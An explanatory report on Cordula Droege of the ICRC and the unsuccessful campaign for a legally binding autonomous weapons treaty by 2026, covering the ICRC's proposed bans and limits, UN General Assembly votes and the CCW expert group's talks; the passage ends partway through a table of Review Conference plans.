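# Cordula Droege and the campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026

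## Who is Cordula Droege, and what did the 2023 appeal ask for?

Cordula Droege is an international lawyer and a director of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps develop the law of war. As its Chief Legal Officer, she spoke for the ICRC during its campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select and strike targets without human intervention. On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric gave the campaign a deadline by asking states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026 (Guterres and Spoljaric, 2023). States have not done so. On 20 November 2026, the ICRC (2026) expressed regret that a conference in Geneva had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

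### Autonomous weapon systems

The ICRC (2021), in a position dated 12 May, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches it, the weapon fires when information from its sensors matches a "target profile", a set of technical indicators, such as an enemy radar's signal, that represents a type of target. The user does not choose the specific object or person it hits, and may not know when or where it will strike. To tell whether a weapon is autonomous, the ICRC asks whether a person chose the specific target.

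A weapon can meet this definition without being new or sophisticated. Warships already carried defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, tanks had similar protection, and some loitering munitions could seek out radars. The ICRC's paper mentions that landmines are also considered crude autonomous weapons. A drone whose operator approves each strike falls outside the definition, even if software found the target. So does a program that only proposes targets, such as Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, according to *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026). However, many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets, and the ICRC warned that a software upgrade or a change of military doctrine would be enough to let them fire on their own.

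In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from landmines. Armies mostly used autonomous weapons against objects and for short periods, kept civilians out of the area, and had an operator watching who could step in. That description is out of date. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. He also reports the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. To support the claim that AI identified the targets at Bakhmut, he quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest in it.

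### What the law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to a war may fight. Just Security quotes Droege as calling it "modest and imperfect". She says the law accepts that both sides will kill, injure and destroy, but forbids them to dehumanise their adversary.

Three of its principles apply to every attack, and Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, briefly defines them in Swissinfo's *'We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons'* (2024). Distinction means targeting only combatants or military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, which lawyers measure against the military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions are all the feasible measures an attacker must take to avoid civilian harm, such as checking the target or calling off the strike.

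In the ICRC's reading, the duty to comply with IHL falls on a weapon's user rather than the weapon, and autonomy makes this duty difficult to meet. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to search a district for armoured vehicles over several hours. The commander has to judge in advance whether destroying a vehicle would be proportionate, but that depends on who is standing beside it when the drone finds it. This judgement is feasible if the area is small, the time is short and the class of targets is narrow, but it becomes closer to a guess as each of these expands.

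IHL also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC concludes that this ban already covers autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) recalls that the parties to the main weapons convention reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to autonomous weapons.

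Hinds told Swissinfo that there is "no regulatory gap" in the sense that IHL covers any weapon. She still wanted new rules to settle which autonomous weapons the existing law prohibits and how it constrains the others, and to address ethical and security concerns that go beyond it. A government that thinks the general rules are clear enough can agree that IHL covers these weapons but conclude that states need only apply it better. The disagreement is largely about whether those rules give definite answers for a weapon whose user does not pick the target.

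### The ICRC and the weapons convention

The ICRC is a neutral and independent organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Because it is not a state, it has no vote in treaty negotiations and must rely on persuasion. It also says little in public about the conduct of particular armies. Hinds, for example, declined to comment on Israel's use of AI in Gaza because the ICRC raises such matters confidentially with the parties to a conflict. The ICRC can still campaign publicly about a type of weapon, since doing so doesn't require it to accuse anyone.

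Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties, to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Its Protocol IV prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread, and the ICRC cited this in a June 2026 advocacy paper as the precedent for autonomous weapons. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and in 2016 moved the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where state delegations debate possible rules. The group's Chair later collected these in successive drafts known as the rolling text. The GGE cannot make law, so it reports to the parties, who may decide to open negotiations on a protocol, mainly at their periodic Review Conference.

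The CCW decides by consensus rather than by vote, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. A state with doubts can let a text through by staying silent, but a single state can block a text that all the others want. Even the threat of an objection has an effect, because a Chair who hopes for agreement has to soften any wording that a delegation might oppose. In October 2023 Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, complained that a small number of states had blocked progress in this way. The advantage of consensus is that any protocol adopted has at least the acquiescence of the major military powers, whose weapons matter most. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but these do not oblige states to give up a weapon.

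### Droege's career and responsibilities

Droege holds a doctorate in law from Heidelberg and a master's degree from the London School of Economics. She worked at the Max Planck Institute for International Law, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Commission of Jurists before joining the ICRC in 2005. According to The London Conference's *Cordula Droege*, she headed the ICRC's legal advisers to operations and was chief of staff to its President before becoming Chief Legal Officer and head of the Legal Division. Atlas Women's *Cordula Droege*, dated June 2020, lists her in that post. The post made her responsible for the ICRC's work to uphold, implement and develop IHL and, according to Just Security's *Cordula Droege*, for its advocacy on humanitarian disarmament, the effort to restrict weapons because of the suffering they cause.

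Her author page on the ICRC's law blog, *Cordula Droege*, now lists her as Director of International Law, Movement and Partnerships. She is still responsible for IHL and disarmament, and also directs policy work, the archives and cooperation with the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The post includes a seat on the Directorate, the ICRC's executive body.

Droege's title probably changed in mid-2026. She was still Chief Legal Officer when she addressed the UN Security Council in September 2025. The previous directors' four-year terms began on 1 July 2022, according to an ICRC news release. An organisation chart dated June 2026 (ICRC, 2026) already includes the new directorship, but it lists posts, not names, so it does not prove that she had started by then.

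Neither position allows her to set policy alone. According to the ICRC's account of its governing bodies, the Assembly, a body of 15 to 25 Swiss nationals, formulates policy and appoints the directors, while the President represents the organisation internationally. Staff lawyers present and defend the resulting position. Laurent Gisel, another ICRC lawyer, told Gault in October 2026 that states should prohibit specific categories of autonomous weapons and restrict others. Hinds had asked for the same in 2024, and so had the ICRC in 2021. Because these lawyers speak for the same institution, their agreement is expected and is little evidence of what any of them would argue independently.

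### From the 2021 position to the 2023 appeal

The ICRC first voiced public concern about autonomous weapons in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits. For some years it left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared good practice. In May 2021 it recommended legally binding rules: a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, and restrictions on the rest. It still considered political declarations and technical standards useful as additions to a treaty.

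In the paper, the ICRC also responded to the claim that autonomous weapons would comply with the law better than human soldiers do. It considered this the wrong comparison, because people are responsible in both cases. It said the comparison should be between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who do not, since the second group has more trouble foreseeing the effects. This argument is persuasive about responsibility, but evidence is needed to settle how often each kind of weapon would hit civilians.

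Spoljaric became President in October 2022 and so inherited this position. A year later she took its substance into the joint appeal with Guterres, a text of about a page. Guterres and Spoljaric, in *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, give several reasons for acting:

- Autonomous weapons may make war seem less risky and so lower the threshold for starting or escalating one.
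- The targeting of humans by machines crosses a moral line.
- Robotics and AI that could go into such weapons are becoming easier to obtain, and scientists and industry leaders have themselves raised the alarm.
- Without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules of IHL apply.

The appeal asks for a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Its example is a weapon controlled by machine learning, which it describes as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description is imprecise, since many machine-learning systems stop changing after training. The 2021 paper was more precise and separated two problems, software whose workings people cannot understand and software that changes its behaviour during use.

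On targeting people, the appeal says international law should prohibit machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement. The ICRC's 2021 position had specified weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". The difference could matter to a negotiator because an autonomous missile that sinks a warship also takes lives, but the ICRC's position would restrict such a weapon without necessarily banning it.

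Guterres and Spoljaric want limits on where, when and for how long armies use all other autonomous weapons, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also want to require that people can supervise the weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off. The appeal leaves the exact limits to negotiators. It omits, for example, the ICRC's earlier suggestion to confine use to situations where no civilians are present.

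The appeal asked world leaders to launch negotiations and conclude them by 2026, little more than three years away. It names no forum for the negotiations, and mentions the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly only as places where states had talked for more than a decade. Governments that had lost patience with consensus could therefore endorse it as easily as those that insisted on the CCW. But when Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal in August 2026, they called the CCW's Review Conference that November the "clearest path available".

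### Droege's words and the institution's

Droege has made few statements of her own on autonomous weapons. The fullest is her *UN Security Council* statement of September 2025, which deals with military AI in general. The others are some short posts on Bluesky and a signed article that the ICRC's blog published on 15 October 2026, Droege (2026), *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*. The article is the only one of the twelve posts on her author page labelled "Autonomous Weapons". Even in these statements she speaks in her official role, and she told the Council in New York that her remarks drew on the ICRC's 160 years of experience on the battlefield.

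The ICRC has published far more on the subject without naming an author. These texts include the 2021 position, the legal paper of October 2025, the advocacy paper of June 2026, a working paper that the ICRC (2026) prepared for the last session of the GGE, which opened on 31 August, and the statement of 20 November on the failed mandate. Droege ran the Legal Division for much of this time and may well have shaped some of them, but that is a guess, and their arguments are the ICRC's. When she shared the legal paper on her Bluesky feed (2026) on 14 October 2025, she added her own remark that existing IHL "does not hold all the answers".

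Spoljaric speaks as President in both joint appeals, in a statement the ICRC (2026) published on 12 November 2026 urging states not to leave the future of warfare to machines, and in the address Spoljaric (2026) gave to the Security Council on 24 November. When Droege asked the Council for a binding instrument in 2025, she said she was reiterating the joint appeal of the Secretary-General and the President.

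## What should the treaty say, and how does Droege argue for it?

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, dated 19 March 2024, is its most detailed proposal for a treaty. In December 2023, the General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to gather views on autonomous weapons for a report, and the ICRC replied with seven pages of suggested provisions and the reasons for them. Droege was Chief Legal Officer at the time, but the document has no named author and nothing in it identifies her as a writer, so its proposals are attributed here to the ICRC.

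The submission's case for new law is largely the one Hinds made to Swissinfo: IHL applies, but states interpret it differently and it does not settle the ethical concerns. The ICRC also fears that if armies get used to deploying these weapons loosely, the protection civilians have today could weaken before states agree on written rules.

Governments and campaigners often ask for "human control" over autonomous weapons. The ICRC uses the phrase to mean control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which does not require a person to steer the weapon throughout. An attacker must be able to aim at a particular military objective, limit the damage and reasonably anticipate the harm to civilians. Since a person can sometimes do this with a weapon that selects its own target, the ICRC does not ask for a ban on all such weapons.

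### The two prohibitions

The ICRC wants the treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Users must be able to understand, predict and explain how a weapon will work, particularly what will trigger it to fire, and they must be able to predict and limit its effects. If either condition isn't met, the treaty would prohibit developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using the weapon. The ban would cover weapons that are unpredictable by design and those that become unpredictable because of how they are used.

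The ICRC applied this reasoning to machine learning in its October 2025 position paper. Some systems could change how they function after an attack has begun, and complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody programmed into the individual drones. A commander would then know only how likely each possible outcome was. The ICRC concluded that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal.

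Commanders already use weapons whose effects are uncertain, however, since shells scatter and guided missiles sometimes miss. Gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter, but perhaps nobody has measured how a learning system fails in conditions that are new to it. The ICRC asks for prediction with "a reasonable degree of certainty", so negotiators would still have to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

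The other proposed ban covers autonomous weapons that target people. It would apply to any such weapon that fires because of "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles that of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The legal argument for this ban is that a person can gain or lose protection within seconds. IHL forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves, and on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. In the 2025 paper, the ICRC gives examples of how hard it is to tell who is protected. A sensor may mistake a soldier laying down a rifle for one about to shoulder it. Even governments disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as an offer to talk. The ICRC adds that a swarm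 unable to recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, and that using one might violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

In 2024 the ICRC also argued on ethical grounds that killing people through a machine process undermines both the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person who dies. It left this argument out of the 2025 paper as beyond its scope. Better sensors might one day recognise surrender as reliably as a frightened soldier does, which would weaken the legal argument but not the ethical one. The ethical argument, however, has little force for a government that doesn't share its premise.

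### Limits on the weapons that remain

For autonomous weapons outside both bans, the ICRC's 2024 text would require states to protect civilians through measures that include:

- attacking only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars
- limiting where, when and in what situations the weapon operates
- capping the number of strikes it can carry out
- enabling a person, as far as feasible, to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off
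- fitting a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a back-up that deactivates the weapon, where a person cannot intervene

The restriction to objects that are military "by nature" is narrower than current IHL, which also allows attacks on objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. For example, a civilian truck becomes a lawful target when it carries soldiers to the front and stops being one when the army gives it back, whereas a tank's status is far more stable. A weapon that recognises trucks by shape cannot detect when a truck's status changes, and the ICRC points out that fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.

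The 2025 paper explains why so many limits are necessary. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins, and the ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore judge every possible strike at that moment, which is feasible only within narrow limits.

The 2025 paper is also stricter than the 2024 submission on one point. In the submission, the ICRC suggested avoiding "concentrations of civilians", whereas in the paper it wanted to confine autonomous weapons to situations with no civilians or civilian objects, as it had in 2021. The paper's rule would forbid an attack on a country road with an occasional car, which the submission's might allow.

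Some scholars outside the ICRC support the same combination of bans and limits. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey endorse it in an Asia Times article and argue that clear rules would help stop autonomy from making violence easier to unleash.

### One weapon on two missions

Suppose a navy has a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. The navy sends it over open water for an hour to destroy enemy radars. Later, technicians load a new target profile and release it over a town to strike people whose shape and body heat match those of armed fighters. The ICRC's rules would apply to these two uses as follows.

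| Proposed rule | Radars at sea, for one hour | People in a town |
|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Lawful if the user knows which signals trigger a strike and how the drone reacts to jamming and decoys | Probably unlawful, since the user cannot foresee who will match the profile |
| No targeting of people | Lawful, even if sailors near the radar die | Unlawful |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Lawful if the profile excludes the navigation radars of merchant ships | Unlawful, since the targets are not objects |
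| Limits on time, area and situation | Lawful if the area is small and clear of civilian shipping | Unlawful while residents remain, under both the 2024 and 2025 versions |
| Limit on the number of strikes | Easy to meet, since the drone has one warhead | Equally easy for one drone, but a swarm would need a cap |
| Supervision and deactivation | The operator needs a working link, or the drone needs a way to disable itself | The same, although an operator may have only seconds to notice a surrender |

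The ICRC's treaty would forbid the mission even if the commander had good evidence that all civilians had left the town. Existing IHL allows attacks on the remaining fighters, and a military lawyer who trusted the sensors might approve the mission, so here the proposal most clearly changes the law instead of clarifying it.

The treaty could even affect the mission at sea. The proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" against people, so a state could not own the drone if the manufacturer had built in the human profile. Otherwise, the drone would be legal until someone added the profile. Inspectors would struggle to tell from the outside whether the profile had been built in or added later.

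### What the 2026 draft left out

By August 2026 the GGE had a draft report containing elements of a possible instrument. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published on 28 August, the ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations. It especially wanted to keep the definition, the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, the detailed measures on human judgement and control, and the requirement to test weapons in realistic conditions.

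But the draft did not ban targeting people. It also no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, as the Chair's texts of May and December 2025 had. The ICRC proposed a paragraph to fill each gap, partly so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL. It also argued, as it had not in the 2025 paper, that police forces might acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. The ICRC added that armed groups and criminals might get them too.

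The new paragraph on targeting people was narrower than the 2024 version. It would prohibit developing and using such weapons, but it does not mention producing, stockpiling or transferring them. The ICRC also did not propose adding its rule about keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. It probably kept its requests small because any state in the body could object. It still supports the ban, and on 3 December 2026 its law blog published a post calling for one, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

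### Droege's own case

In a less technical statement to the Security Council in September 2025, Droege conceded that autonomous weapons have a military advantage, because they can find and attack targets where the enemy has cut communications. But she summarized the ICRC's case against unpredictable weapons, arguing that AI makes it more likely that users will be unable to "understand, predict, and control" a weapon's functioning and effects, which would make the weapon indiscriminate and unlawful. She asked only for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and did not mention a separate ban on targeting people. She also asked states to conclude the treaty "as soon as possible", without repeating the 2026 deadline.

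Most of her argument was historical. She told the Council that promoters of new weapons have always called them more humane or more precise. In the First World War they advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and in the 1980s they presented blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She argued that today's most technologically advanced conflicts had brought "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians.

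The history is a good reason to distrust sales claims, but it doesn't show that this one is false. Blinding lasers are an awkward example because states banned them before armies had fielded them, leaving few battlefield results to compare with the promise. The devastation in recent wars could also be due to factors other than the technology, such as how many strikes commanders ordered and how much civilian harm they accepted. Droege named no conflict and gave no figures. She concluded, more cautiously than her examples suggest, that states should judge military AI on a realistic assessment of its likely compliance with IHL rather than on its developers' hopes.

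Droege returned to the subject in her blog post, a month before the Review Conference. The Council statement mainly warned about developers' promises, but in the post she puts the responsibility on governments. She mainly argues that AI will not limit itself in war, so states "must establish rules" on autonomous weapons.

### What autonomous weapons have done so far

In a March edition of its position paper, the ICRC (2026) described much the same restrained use of autonomous weapons as in 2021, but warned that armies were loosening the constraints. An earlier sign was the deployment of a drone made by the company Saker, which CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cited in February 2024 as evidence that the time to regulate was running out.

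Accounts conflict on whether such weapons have killed people. In August 2026 Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon to target humans directly. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote in November that autonomous drones had already killed people at Bakhmut, "probably for the first time". The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as confirmation, since he relies on the drone maker Kokhanovskyy, who said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, this is the kind of use that the ICRC fears would leave no survivors.

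The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are a different kind of case. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, Russian drones that their operators could no longer control attacked the city on 6 July 2026. Developers had trained the drones to find fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people running for shelter: Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls this the first reported case of autonomous weapons "being used against civilians", but says the civilians were not the target. His account is therefore compatible with Al-Monitor's report, and there is still better evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people than that they have selected people to kill.

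A ban on targeting people would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia attack. The relevant rules are the less prominent ones, which require autonomous weapons to be kept away from civilians, supervised, and used only against objects that are military by nature, which fuel canisters are not. The last of these restrictions had disappeared from the GGE's draft.

The Bakhmut account also affects the ICRC's argument about timing. In 2025 the ICRC wrote that weapons bans work best when they are adopted before the weapons are used, as with exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. If autonomous weapons have already hunted soldiers, landmines are the closer precedent. The landmine ban came after decades of harm and greatly reduced the number of victims, but some military powers still refuse to give up their mines.

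### Whether existing law is enough

The United Kingdom holds that existing IHL is sufficient, according to the political blog Slugger O'Toole (2026). The ICRC's own work gives this position some support, because the ICRC derives most of its restrictions from current rules and accepts that a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should already impose many of them. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. If he is right, the law was adequate in Zaporizhzhia and the attackers broke it.

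The ICRC replies that national reviews can't replace shared limits, because governments interpret the rules differently. An attacker could claim, for instance, that fuel near the front is a military objective because of how it is used. A treaty that let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature would rule out this defence. The British position also doesn't rebut the case for a ban on targeting people, since the ICRC wants that ban because existing law may not go far enough.

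Responsibility is also disputed. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that nobody can be held culpable under IHL when an autonomous weapon acts unlawfully, because nobody understands or controls the system well enough. The ICRC doesn't go this far. It left the difficulties of accountability out of its 2025 paper, but insisted that the people who plan and launch an attack remain answerable for judging whether it is lawful.

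A government can want clearer standards without wanting a treaty. In February 2023, the United States announced a legally non-binding declaration of best practices for military AI (The Washington Times, 2023). Such guidelines are quicker to agree on and easier to revise than a treaty, but states can ignore them when they become inconvenient. GIGA considers them clearly insufficient.

Compliance is a harder problem for the ICRC. Britain's 2025 defence review predicted that the country's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards, and the ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up weapons before their rivals do. Still, it argued in 2024 that states should not delay clear prohibitions while they work out how to verify them, noting that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions. A treaty adopted before verification is settled might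 restrain reckless armies less than careful ones.

Slugger O'Toole also questions the value of human involvement. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians along the Dnipro, in the Kherson region, amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The attacks killed nearly 150 civilians in ten months, and the commission called them part of a "coordinated state policy". No rule about autonomy would stop people who intend to kill civilians. The ICRC's proposals address the different problem of a commander who wants to obey the law but cannot foresee what the weapon will hit.

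### Whether autonomy makes attacks more precise

Supporters of military AI argue that people make mistakes under pressure, and that machines could spare civilians by targeting more precisely and complying better with the law. The ICRC's *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024), the audio version of a blog post, presents this argument and the reply that AI-enabled decisions can be as bad as human ones or worse. Erica Harper (2024) of the Geneva Academy, who wrote the post, accepts that AI might reduce some harm but considers the risks profound. Davit Khachatryan, who writes on AI and IHL, also thinks AI could bring greater precision, but only with built-in limits on where and when a system operates, relentless testing and a real human veto.

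The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI gives a blunter answer: these technologies often increase the risks to civilians rather than making battlefields safer. The ICRC has not published a comparison of results from autonomous and human-directed strikes that would settle this claim.

Its definition of an autonomous weapon is a better reply to the argument about accuracy. The proposed treaty would not cover a missile that uses AI to steer and lock on to a target chosen by a person, so an army could keep much of the gain in accuracy while a person still decides what to hit. Accuracy alone would not have helped the owner of a civilian truck that matched a target profile.

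This reply is weakest when jamming cuts the link between operator and weapon, which is where Droege acknowledged that autonomy is useful. If no one can choose the target during the flight, an army has to choose it before launch, use an autonomous weapon within the ICRC's limits, or call off the attack. Those limits would still allow an autonomous strike on a radar or a warship but not on soldiers, so a government fighting under heavy jamming would have to give up a weapon that its enemy might keep.

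## Did the campaign meet its 2026 deadline?

The campaign missed its deadline. In their 2023 joint appeal, the UN and ICRC asked world leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". By early December 2026 states had not launched them, and the GGE will not meet again until March 2027. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report on KSL, gives 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, an easier goal that states also missed.

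The General Assembly in New York passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities every autumn. Meanwhile, the CCW parties in Geneva worked on a text that any one of them could block.

### Four resolutions in New York

Austria led the resolutions. Each draft goes to the First Committee, where all UN members deal with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly, usually in December. The committee votes were as follows.

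| Year and draft | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, L.56 | The Secretary-General should collect views and report on them | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024, L.77 | States should hold informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025, L.41 | CCW parties should work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
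| 2026, L.37 | CCW parties should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly adopted the 2023 draft as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It adopted the 2024 draft as resolution 79/62, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. The same countries sit in both bodies, so the differences from the committee totals come from absences and a few changed votes.

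A resolution of this kind can commission a report, convene a meeting and show how many governments support an idea, but it cannot oblige a state to negotiate. The Assembly also has no authority over the CCW, a separate treaty whose parties make their own decisions. The Assembly could have started its own treaty talks, but none of the four texts did that.

In *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), Stop Killer Robots blamed this caution on a small number of militarised states, which it said had weakened the 2024 text and kept formal work on an instrument inside the CCW. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it called that year's text "a modest approach" that avoided prejudging the outcome in Geneva.

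The 2026 text went furthest. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it on 29 October, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 texts, so by this vote the campaign had lost the support of a major military power.

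Governments could vote for "an instrument" without supporting a treaty, because the term also covers voluntary guidelines. A better measure of support for a treaty is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the Review Conference. Ninety-eight is still a large number, but the gap between it and the 163 votes helps explain why a lopsided vote in New York had so little effect in Geneva three weeks later.

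### The Secretary-General's report and the May consultations

In 2024, Guterres published the report the Assembly had requested, after governments and organisations, including the ICRC, had sent in their views. He repeated his call for a legally binding instrument by 2026 and warned that "time is running out". He favoured two tiers of rules, with prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest. These were his own conclusions, and the states that contributed views had not agreed to them.

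Ninety-six states attended the consultations in New York in May 2025. They were the Assembly's first informal talks devoted to the subject, and countries outside the CCW could take part. The GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, briefed delegates on the work in Geneva. According to his speech, Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group had a three-year mandate for the first time. It had to report to the Review Conference at the end of 2026, but the parties had asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

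In her speech on 12 May, Spoljaric raised matters that CCW delegates tend to leave aside. In ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), she asked what would happen if autonomous weapons spread to armed groups or if police forces used them. She also encouraged states to think about how to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings".

The meeting broadened the discussion but produced no text because the Assembly had given it no mandate to draft one. In the 2025 resolution, states encouraged "further exchanges" without specifying their form or scheduling another round.

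### Droege's "as soon as possible"

In September 2025, Droege asked the Security Council for a treaty "as soon as possible" but gave no year. With fifteen months left, the omission could look like a quiet retreat from the deadline.

That reading is doubtful, because Spoljaric had also left out 2026 four months earlier, in a speech that recalled the 2023 appeal and urged states to start negotiations. On 27 September Droege shared an ICRC statement on Bluesky with a warning against letting military AI develop "without human oversight and regulation", again without giving a date. Droege had also told the Council that she was reiterating the joint appeal, which contained the deadline. Her wording therefore matches the ICRC's public language at the time and is poor evidence of a personal view about what was achievable.

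People other than Droege delivered several of the ICRC's main interventions. Spoljaric delivered one in May 2025, and Laurent Gisel, who heads the Legal Division's arms unit, gave the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) on 14 October, a day before Droege's blog article appeared. Journalists reporting on the Review Conference quoted the ICRC as an institution rather than Droege.

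### What the Geneva group achieved

The GGE had a narrower task than writing a treaty. In 2023, the parties told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a CCW document from the UN (2025). The task left open what kind of instrument this would be.

Even routine CCW business was difficult by then. At the parties' annual meeting in November 2024, Russia blocked the rules of procedure, so delegates continued informally, and the public livestream ended before they reached anything substantive. A year later, Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, observed that it seemed hard to find a delegation willing to chair the Review Conference. It was not surprised, because some states had so often used procedural arguments to prevent debate.

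The drafting went better. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The group overran its preferred date but adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the Chair later told the conference's preparatory committee (UN transcript, 2026).

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, gives the fullest account of what the states agreed. The elements describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases where the people planning and carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing. Under the elements, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to deactivate the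 weapons where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily, and responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

Agreement on so much detail was real progress after more than a decade of talks, but it required concessions. The ICRC pointed out in a working paper that the group had failed to agree on the substance of any prohibition or restriction and had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL. The proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text, which also still lacked a ban on targeting people.

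### The appeal of August 2026

On 25 August, six days before the GGE's last session, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, writing that "this year must mark a turning point". Alessandra Vellucci, a UN spokesperson, read it out in Geneva, and Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) gives long extracts. They said that their concerns had not changed but "the risks have intensified", and warned that machines might soon select and attack people on their own, which they called a "moral red line". The speed of weapons development, they said, had widened the gap between what the technology could do and what the rules covered.

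The new appeal presented the Review Conference as a way to move towards binding rules, and in June the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* had described it as a chance to "launch negotiations for a new protocol". The conference would last five days in late November, so even if it succeeded completely, the treaty would have had to wait until 2027 or later. By the summer of 2026, the campaign was in practice trying to start negotiations before the end of the year.

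### Competing plans for the Review Conference

Governments arrived in Geneva with incompatible proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol within about a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol in 2028.

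In a paper dated 4 November, the United States proposed non-binding guidelines. It argued that states could apply these immediately, without ratification, and revise them as technology and military practice changed. It also said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The American timetable allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version and until 2031 for a report to the next Review Conference, which makes the advantage in speed less obvious. But a protocol would not take effect quickly either, because it binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, had 111 parties in May 2026.

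| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
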